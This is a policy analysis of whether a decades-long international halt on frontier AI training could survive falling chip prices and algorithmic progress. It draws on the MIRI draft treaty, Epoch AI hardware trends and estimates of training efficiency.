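# Sustaining a decades-long moratorium on AI as illicit training becomes cheaper

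## What a decades-long halt on AI would have to withstand

A moratorium on AI, or halt, is a worldwide ban on training AI systems above an agreed level, which governments enforce until stated conditions are met. In one version, governments would stop work on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, until scientists finished developing brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Humanity would then decide what kind of AI to build, if any, with the help of emulated people, whose abilities it might be possible to extend.

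The idea's best-known supporters are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt. In a footnote to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leading figures, think humans should become more capable before attempting alignment, for instance through "uploading" (brain emulation). Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares now put more weight on biotechnology that would raise human intelligence directly, as they explain in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say such a regime cannot last forever, because they expect that sooner or later researchers will find much cheaper ways of making AI or a rogue actor will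 get round the ban. In their view, a halt can therefore only buy time for something else.

Emulation would need a lot of that time. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the three capabilities the field needs: recording brain activity, reconstructing a brain's wiring and turning both into a working model. The Allen Institute's summary of that report, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, puts a human emulation at "likely a few decades away". Work on animals makes that estimate plausible. According to the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, researchers have had the complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm for nearly forty years, and the best simulation of it crawls but cannot learn. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The same essay estimates that superintelligent AI could cut the remaining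 work on a human brain to about a year, but a halt would rule out that help.

### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers, by repeated calculation over huge amounts of data, until the model performs well. Running the model, called inference, uses the finished numbers to produce answers. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Frontier training needs thousands of specialised AI chips working together. The standard chip of 2023 and 2024 was Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. The power of other hardware is often expressed in H100-equivalents.

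Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Proposals for a halt therefore target training, the only stage at which a dangerous system needs a large amount of rare equipment. They set a threshold, either an amount of training compute or a size of chip cluster, above which a rule applies.

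### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed set of rules for such a halt is a treaty text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. These are the main limits:

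| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) | Registered and kept in declared, monitored facilities |

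People could keep running existing models. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and requires governments to locate chips already in circulation.

The limit on clusters makes it slow to exceed the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster exempt from registration, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at their rated speed. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Real training runs are slower, so a banned run on such a cluster would take more than two years. Faster chips do not change this figure, because the draft counts computing power rather than chips. But the price of 16 H100-equivalents and the capability of a model trained with 10^24 operations do change over the decades.

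Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's compute threshold low. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they wanted a margin, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They judged the scheme technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in November 2025, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it.

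The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions: a field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open. Governments might also require answers to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Brain emulation is not among the conditions. If its supporters added it, it would be easier to check than a scientific consensus but might take longer to meet.

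The paper concedes that keeping the agreement alive for as long as necessary "may not be practical". It also foresees leaders having to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A halt could therefore collapse without any cheating if enough people in one government came to believe that the other side was about to build superintelligence.

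### Five ways a halt can end

**A covert state project.** A government could sign the agreement and then train a forbidden model in secret. It would have money, secrecy laws and often military sites that no foreigner may enter. The draft agreement allows inspections of suspect sites at short notice, but the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. Read literally, this lets the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory, and the other country would have to rely on its own intelligence services to detect a violation.

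**Open withdrawal.** The draft lets a state leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. During that year it must give up or disable its large clusters, and afterwards it remains exposed to sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Whether other states can act in time depends on the breakout time, the interval between a decision to defect and a finished dangerous system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that their draft makes this interval too short by preserving existing chips. They write that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They kept the chips so that people could still benefit from present-day AI.

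**A small illicit group.** A company, a criminal organisation or a circle of enthusiasts could attempt illicit training without state backing, and might be able to afford it. Finishing 10^24 operations in three months would take about 130 H100s at full rated speed. At the draft's 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, these would cost about $4 million, before electricity, networking and the usual inefficiencies. Scher and colleagues do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. Safety therefore depends on the gap between the legal limit and the amount of computation at which training becomes dangerous, and nobody knows how wide that gap is. Better algorithms narrow it, while cheaper chips let the same group go further past the legal limit on the same budget.

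**Gradual loosening of the rules.** The rules can loosen without anyone cheating. Officials can raise the thresholds or widen the exemptions, which in the draft may allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine. They can also leave the thresholds unchanged while algorithms improve, so that a legal run yields a more capable system every year. In an emergency, the coalition's technical director may change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either founding member can block approval. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a defence against pressure to relax the rules, but it makes tightening them equally hard, and a long halt would need to tighten them repeatedly. With a review conference every three years, members would have ten occasions to argue over the rules during a thirty-year halt.

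**Planned lifting.** Supporters want the conditions to hold and governments to end the ban deliberately. Some plans aim for this much sooner than the emulation proposal does. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Other supporters would not decide in advance when the ban should end. *What happens after we stop AI* compares the situation to a burning house, where one puts out the fire before discussing renovations. Leaving the question open may help to build a coalition, but it gives a government that is tempted to defect no date or event to wait for. Even a planned ending carries a risk that the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists among the drawbacks of restraint. Unused hardware and ideas pile up during a halt, and developers could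 exploit this "overhang" all at once when the halt ends.

### Why one breach might be enough

A breach is a forbidden training run that finishes before anyone stops it. Most arms control tolerates some failure. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet people still generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues hold their proposed agreement to a stricter standard, under which superintelligence must not emerge anywhere "even once". They argue that present training methods do not give developers reliable control over what a system ends up pursuing, and that a system far more capable than people, with its own goals, could permanently disempower humanity.

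A breach could also cause harm indirectly. Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" models includes any that can speed up AI research enough to produce a more dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. Once a model has been trained, the breach is very hard to reverse, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and a state has no known way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted them all.

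How much all this matters depends on a view of the danger that many researchers do not share. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is overwhelmingly more likely that superintelligence would kill everyone, though they add that their book's title does not claim complete certainty. Scher and colleagues base their public case on a far lower figure, a roughly 10% chance of extinction, which they attribute to many experts. They also cite a 2023 survey that asked respondents from leading AI conferences how likely an extremely bad outcome would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. Of those respondents, 38% put the chance at 10% or more, and most put it lower.

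A halt might have an even chance of suffering one dangerous breach. If such a breach leads to extinction one time in ten, the halt leaves a 5% risk of extinction; if it nearly always does, the risk is close to 50%. In both cases, the halt roughly halves the risk compared with letting the same system be built openly. Disagreement over how often a breach would lead to extinction matters for deciding how much surveillance and lost benefit that halving would justify, and whether to treat a breach as fatal or as an emergency that governments could still contain. A training run just over the legal limit would not necessarily produce a dangerous system.

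### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later wanted to. The paper lists fifteen, in four groups: failures to control hardware, erosion of the training thresholds, the arrival of dangerous models, and political obstacles. Barnett then rates each by how easily governments could reverse it.

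Only four of the fifteen count as reversible: tampering with the monitoring of chips, the lobbying power of AI companies, states' refusal of international verification, and a lack of credible enforcement. Six would be difficult to undo, including the spread of untracked chips and techniques for training one model across many small, separate clusters. Barnett considers the remaining five almost impossible to reverse. Three of these are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive and spread without human help. The other two are continued progress in algorithms and the discovery of new, far more efficient approaches to AI. Efficient methods stay known once published, and if they improved enough, a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through computing power would be infeasible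 by then.

These ratings are one specialist's judgements, and Barnett offers no probabilities. Barnett's account of how the failures reinforce one another may be more useful. Untracked chips make states less willing to accept verification, since they cannot be sure what their rivals have hidden, and refusing verification makes chips harder to track. Barnett also finds no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, so a government that waits for an unmistakable warning may get it too late. Barnett recommends acting early with measures that cost fairly little: tracking existing chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in few hands, developing ways to monitor their use, watching what new models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. By contrast, a 2026 commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *The Framework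 Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, argues that the world may already have lost the power to stop AI's advance and should concentrate on governing its use.

Barnett writes about the period before a halt, but most of the fifteen developments could continue during one, and a halt lasting until brain emulation would have to hold them off for decades. The fifteen do not include the falling price of computing power. Barnett treats hardware mainly as a problem of finding and counting chips, which is reasonable for a halt of a few years, but price matters much more over thirty years. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit of 16 H100-equivalents equals roughly 50 to 160 such machines. An ordinary PC would reach that limit after six or seven doublings of the computing power a household can buy for the same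 money.

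## How fast computing power gets cheaper

How soon an ordinary PC achieves those six or seven doublings depends on how fast price-performance improves, meaning the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated 5 November 2026) that the price-performance of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. If PCs kept that pace, one bought for the same money would reach the limit in 10 to 12 years. Graphics chips have improved more slowly over longer periods, and at that rate a PC would take 15 to 17 years.

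### Measuring the trend

Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the total price buyers paid for them. Chips that account for a large share of spending therefore affect the figure far more than chips that offer better value but sell in small numbers. Performance is the rated peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover only the chip module, not the server, network or building.

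The data cover 24 chips and the twelve quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Fitting an exponential curve to them gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

Computing power gets cheaper in jumps because a chip's price changes little after launch, and most of the improvement comes when buyers move to a new generation. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Price-performance grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's method exaggerates the jumps somewhat because it uses one fixed price for every chip except the H100 and the closely related H200.

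An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of about 33% a year. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT examined 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. They found that performance per dollar for 16-bit arithmetic, the kind most relevant to AI, grew by 40.8% a year. They did not adjust for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's recent figure drops to 45%, so the two are fairly close.

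Small differences in how fast computing power gets cheaper lead to large differences in cost over decades. The table gives the cost of the hardware for a fixed training run as a fraction of its starting price.

| Trend continued | Growth a year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 33% | 1/17 | 1/280 | 1/4,700 |
| Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 41% | 1/31 | 1/940 | 1/29,000 |
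| AI chips bought since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1/54 | 1/2,900 | 1/157,000 |

A cluster of 130 H100s, which could reach the draft's training limit in three months, now costs $4 million. On the fastest trend, the same computing power would cost about $75,000 in ten years and $1,400 in twenty. On the slowest, it would cost $240,000 and then $14,000. If either trend lasts twenty years, a hobbyist could then afford a training run that now requires a company's budget.

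### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units onto the same area of silicon, but these gains are running out. The industry roadmap cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank equally in both directions, about 60% more would fit on a chip. AI chips, improving at 49% a year, gain as much in fourteen months. Ho and colleagues think physics allows considerably smaller transistors than the roadmap projects.

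Much of the improvement has come from better chip designs instead. In 2016 Nvidia gave its data-centre chips hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, and a year later it added Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, these two changes raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Introducing such units gives a one-time gain, though designers can keep refining them.

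Lower precision is another gain of this kind. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says there is little or no room to go further. The 49% figure largely excludes this gain because it is based on speed multiplied by the number of bits. A group that learned to train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would get a one-time doubling on top of the trend.

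Memory speed per dollar has grown much more slowly, by only about 5% to 8% a year according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. This matters because a chip has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory. A task limited entirely by memory speed would become three to five times cheaper in twenty years, compared with 2,900 times for pure arithmetic. Training falls between the two, usually closer to arithmetic because it uses each number many times after fetching it. The 49% trend therefore probably overstates how fast real training gets cheaper.

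Memory also takes a growing share of spending on AI chip components. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, rose from 52% to 63% of the total between early 2024 and late 2025. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13–14%. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic into one unit, took about 15% in late 2025. Better packaging lets designers combine several dies in one chip, but a failed package also ruins the expensive parts inside it.

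Chip prices also include the seller's profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that cost with a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's true margin is smaller because the estimate excludes research and software, but Nvidia can spread those costs over several million chips a year. A price near the cost of production would be about five times lower, equal to four years of progress at the current rate. Google avoids Nvidia's margin by paying its manufacturing partners for chips of its own design. Epoch AI's figures show that in late 2025 Google got about two and a half times the performance per dollar from its TPU v6e that buyers of Nvidia's GB300 got.

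### What would continue without AI demand

A halt on training would remove the reason to build ever larger clusters, but some demand for AI chips would remain because the MIRI draft lets people go on running existing models. The effect on the supply chain would be uneven. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that makers cut into chips. Phones, PCs and other products used the rest of those wafers.

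Transistors would therefore probably keep shrinking, at whatever pace those other buyers would pay for. Work on high-bandwidth memory and packaging would lose nearly all its customers. Designers would have little reason to develop new chips specialised for training, and lower sales would raise the design cost per chip. Anyone could still use low-precision training methods, and sellers' profit margins would shrink.

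The 2006–2021 trend is a reasonable first guess for such a world. Most of that period came before AI dominated the market for graphics chips, and price-performance still grew by a third each year. The guess may be too high, because designers then had more room to shrink transistors than they have now. It also assumes that governments don't deliberately limit new chip manufacturing technology.

### Physical and economic limits

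Ho and colleagues estimated how far the energy efficiency of silicon chips can rise. They added the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors to the energy it needs to charge the wires between them. They set a range of achievable values for each uncertain quantity, such as voltage or wire length, and sampled many times at random from these ranges. Their median estimate of the limit is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. The estimate covers only conventional digital chips. Reversible computing, which recovers energy that ordinary chips lose as heat, could exceed the limit if it became practical.

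Epoch AI describes the recent improvement in efficiency both as roughly 40% a year and as a doubling every 2.7 years, which is about 29% a year. At those rates, a 207-fold gain would take 16 to 21 years from the H100's release in 2022. Efficiency would therefore reach the limit about halfway through a thirty-year halt that started now.

Training cannot cost less than the electricity it uses, however cheap chips become. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's purchase price. At that rate, 10^24 operations on H100s use about $20,000 of electricity. That is small compared with $4 million of chips, but it would be most of the cost if chips became 2,900 times cheaper without becoming more efficient. At the estimated limit of efficiency, the electricity would cost less than $100, and a run a thousand times larger would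 use less than $100,000 of electricity. Physical limits may therefore end the trend, but only after a run at the draft's threshold has become very cheap.

The rising cost of fabs, the factories that make chips, could end the fall in computing prices sooner. By an old industry rule of thumb, the price of a new fab doubles every four years, and the most advanced ones now cost tens of billions of dollars. But this adds little to the price of an AI chip. Epoch AI assumes that each wafer used for Nvidia's B200 costs $17,000, which puts the cost of the logic in each chip at about $900. If wafers cost three times as much, the B200 would cost about $1,800 more to make, or about 5% of its selling price.

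Expensive fabs matter more because their owners need enormous sales to recover the investment. A chipmaker that doubted it would get those sales would delay the next generation, and everyone's hardware would improve more slowly. AI accounted for 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, so losing that demand would have hurt the market but not destroyed it. AI's share has probably grown since, so a later halt would discourage new fabs more.

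### The memory shortage of 2026

Computing does not get cheaper every year. Contract prices for conventional DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce (Evertiq, 2026). TrendForce forecast further rises of 90–95% for the first quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *DRAMpocalypse*, 2026), 58–63% for the second (TrendForce, *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, 2026), 13–18% for the third (TrendForce, *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026) and 10–15% for the fourth (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). If these forecasts held, memory now costs roughly six times what it did in the third quarter of 2025.

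The market researcher IDC (2026) blames the memory shortage on demand from AI data centres and on manufacturers that chose profit over expanding output. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, rising to 68% in 2027. IDC expects the average phone to cost 16.5% more in 2027, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. It does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028, according to Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026).

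Higher memory prices directly raise the cost of making AI chips. Epoch AI assumed about $15 a gigabyte for the memory in the B200. TrendForce's 2027 price range for the next generation of memory, as EconoTimes reports it, works out at $24 to $44 a gigabyte. At those prices, the B200's 192 gigabytes would add between $1,700 and $5,600 to a chip that costs $6,400 to make. Epoch AI's price-performance data stop at the end of 2025 and miss most of the rise in memory prices, so price-performance may well have grown by less than 49% in 2026.

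Over thirty years, though, a shortage like this makes little difference. If it doubled the price of a complete machine, it would set the current trend back by 1.7 years. Prices would have to stay high for decades to have a lasting effect, and this shortage comes largely from AI demand, which a halt would reduce.

Memory prices can also change direction quickly. In March 2026 TrendForce expected prices of flash memory, used for storage, to rise by 70–75% in a single quarter. By late November it was forecasting oversupply and falling prices in 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). TrendForce's main forecast for conventional DRAM is that prices will level off in late 2027 and fall in 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Buyers had already slowed their orders slightly, partly because changes in American policy might affect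 data centre construction. Serious negotiations over a halt could slow orders far more.

### A flood of used chips

By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. If a moratorium left the chips' owners with more computing power than they could use, many would want to sell, especially those who had borrowed to buy. New chips would have to compete with used ones, which would push prices down. Memory makers would move factories back to making ordinary memory, which would make PCs cheaper too.

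Old chips would suit an illicit group better than a business. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, but the chips generally keep working. Data centres replace them partly because newer chips do more with the same electricity, but the extra electricity would matter little to a group planning a single three-month run. If used H100s sold for a tenth of their 2025 price, the 130-chip cluster would cost about $400,000, a drop that would otherwise take almost six years at the current rate of progress.

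The MIRI draft would keep large clusters in monitored facilities, which should prevent most such sales. The danger is greatest if demand collapses before inspectors have registered the chips, for instance while governments are still negotiating.

A halt could thus make computing cheaper at first but slow later progress. Suppose lower profit margins and sales of used chips cut prices fivefold at once, and price-performance then grew by 33% a year. Computing would stay cheaper for about fourteen years than if there had been no halt and price-performance had kept growing by 49% a year. If growth after the halt were only 15% a year, computing would stay cheaper for about six years, and the price of the $4 million cluster would still fall to about $49,000 after twenty years.

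## How fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls

Those prices are for a fixed number of operations, but the number needed to train a model to a given ability also falls over time as researchers find better methods and prepare better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If a model trained this year matches one from last year with a third of the training compute, progress was threefold. Published estimates run from about 1.2 to 60 times a year. Over twenty years, progress of 1.2 times a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of 38, and three times a year cuts it by a factor of 3.5 billion.

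### The historical baseline

The usual figure is about three times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, derived it from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, comparing how well each predicted the next word in standard texts. They began with a scaling law, an equation for a model's prediction error L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues assume that each weight and each word of text counts for a fixed percentage more every year. In the equation, a 2023 model is therefore equivalent to a larger 2012 model trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying the two yearly gains gives the yearly saving in compute.

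On this measure, the compute needed for a given level of prediction halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, within a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, a lead author, called that assumption clearly false in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, and accepted that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Developers also enlarged their training runs as they improved their methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

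The cost of running models has fallen at a similar rate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell five- to tenfold a year between 2024 and 2025. When they removed the effect of cheaper hardware and looked only at openly available models, where competition keeps prices close to costs, the gain was about threefold a year. The match with the training figure may be a coincidence, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled one estimate for running models with three for training them to get a gain of 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

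### Catching up with an ability that already exists

Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, reached a much higher figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index that averages ten tests. For each score, Scher plotted over time the least compute anyone had yet used to reach it, and calculated a yearly rate of decline from the slope. The median rate was 16 times a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60 times. Scher forecast a rate of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

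Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how such rates can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher on tests, with about a tenth of the training compute.

The individual lines are very noisy. Nearly all of them are fitted to between two and eight models, and their slopes imply that the computing power needed falls by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 30,000 a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried much the same method and found factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but considered the method quite unreliable.

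The figure may also be too high. The first model to reach a score may have wasted compute, which would make later models look more efficient than they are. Leaving out two suspected cases, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, lowers the weighted average to 44 but leaves the median at 16. Newer models often do far more calculation before they answer, which raises their scores but isn't counted in their pre-training compute. Some developers also train their models to do well on the tests.

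Distillation matters more for a halt. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and estimates usually leave out the compute used for the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Scher counts this reduction because developers who are catching up can use models that already exist. That is reasonable for measuring how fast an ability spreads, but as Ho points out in the Epoch AI newsletter, distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability without letting anyone reach a higher one on the same compute.

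The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, so an illicit group could use them as teachers. The computing power needed to reproduce the abilities of the last legal models could therefore keep falling, perhaps at something like Scher's rate for the first few years. But a halt is mainly meant to prevent more capable systems, which would have no teacher. The faster rate possible with a teacher would matter if some developer already had a dangerous model when the halt began.

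### A few large inventions or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that past gains did not come from a steady stream of small improvements, which makes future progress harder to predict. They removed modern components from small models, one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most of these removals raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

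Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since about 2018, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of error and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, and estimated that the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from cut it by a further factor of 3.7. They put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, the gain might be only 20-fold.

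Part of the historical trend may reflect larger training runs rather than new inventions. If researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer and developers had only trained larger and larger ones, each new model would still have looked more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same size. This could have appeared as yearly progress in a statistical model like the one behind the baseline. A halt limits the size of training runs, so gains of this kind would stop.

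The finding depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the factor of 352 is accurate only if a pattern seen in very small models holds across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out methods introduced after 2023.

Building on this work, Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 come to less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. Much of the other work fits software to particular chips, which is limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

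As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, software optimisation 2.5 and better data 8. By that estimate, the cost would have fallen 100-fold without cheaper hardware, or 1.9-fold a year.

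Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents the argument as provisional. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques, used in recent Chinese models, that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The reader estimated that one of them, a training method called Muon, halves the compute needed. Byrnes then raised the estimate for core methods from between three- and fivefold to its current level of up to tenfold.

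Better data may explain more of the gain than better methods do. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued this but noted that new methods had recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested it by training models with the published designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better designs. The combined gain was 1.57 times a year. Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same crawl of the web, and selection cannot keep yielding gains forever. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection helps large models less.

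### Whether new methods need large experiments

Many past algorithmic discoveries did not require large experiments, so a cap on training would not necessarily slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 techniques used in the pre-training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each original paper. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, 250 times below the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Under either of two limits, eight H100s or the compute that trained GPT-2, researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 techniques.

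These figures probably understate the compute the discoveries took, because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work showing that a technique also worked in large models. Among techniques that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the typical technique would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations by 2028. But researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and give up on failures sooner.

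It is harder to test an idea cheaply at full size. Ho quotes a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many improvements look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones. Small experiments can also lead researchers to discard an idea that would have worked well in a large model. DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that developers short of hardware can still make progress, but adds that the model's most effective techniques work best at scale.

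Under a cap on training, researchers would therefore probably keep having ideas but find it hard to learn which ones work. They would still have noticed the Transformer, because it already had a sixfold advantage at 10^15 operations in small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Over a long halt, untested ideas would accumulate, and a group planning a single illicit run would have to guess which to use, at the risk of wasting the run.

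### What rate would survive a halt

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since 2018, excluding the Transformer | up to about 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | Designs and data in small open models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, 2012–2023, in ever larger runs | 2.1 |
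| Ho and colleagues | All pre-training gains, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Best guess for all training in early 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

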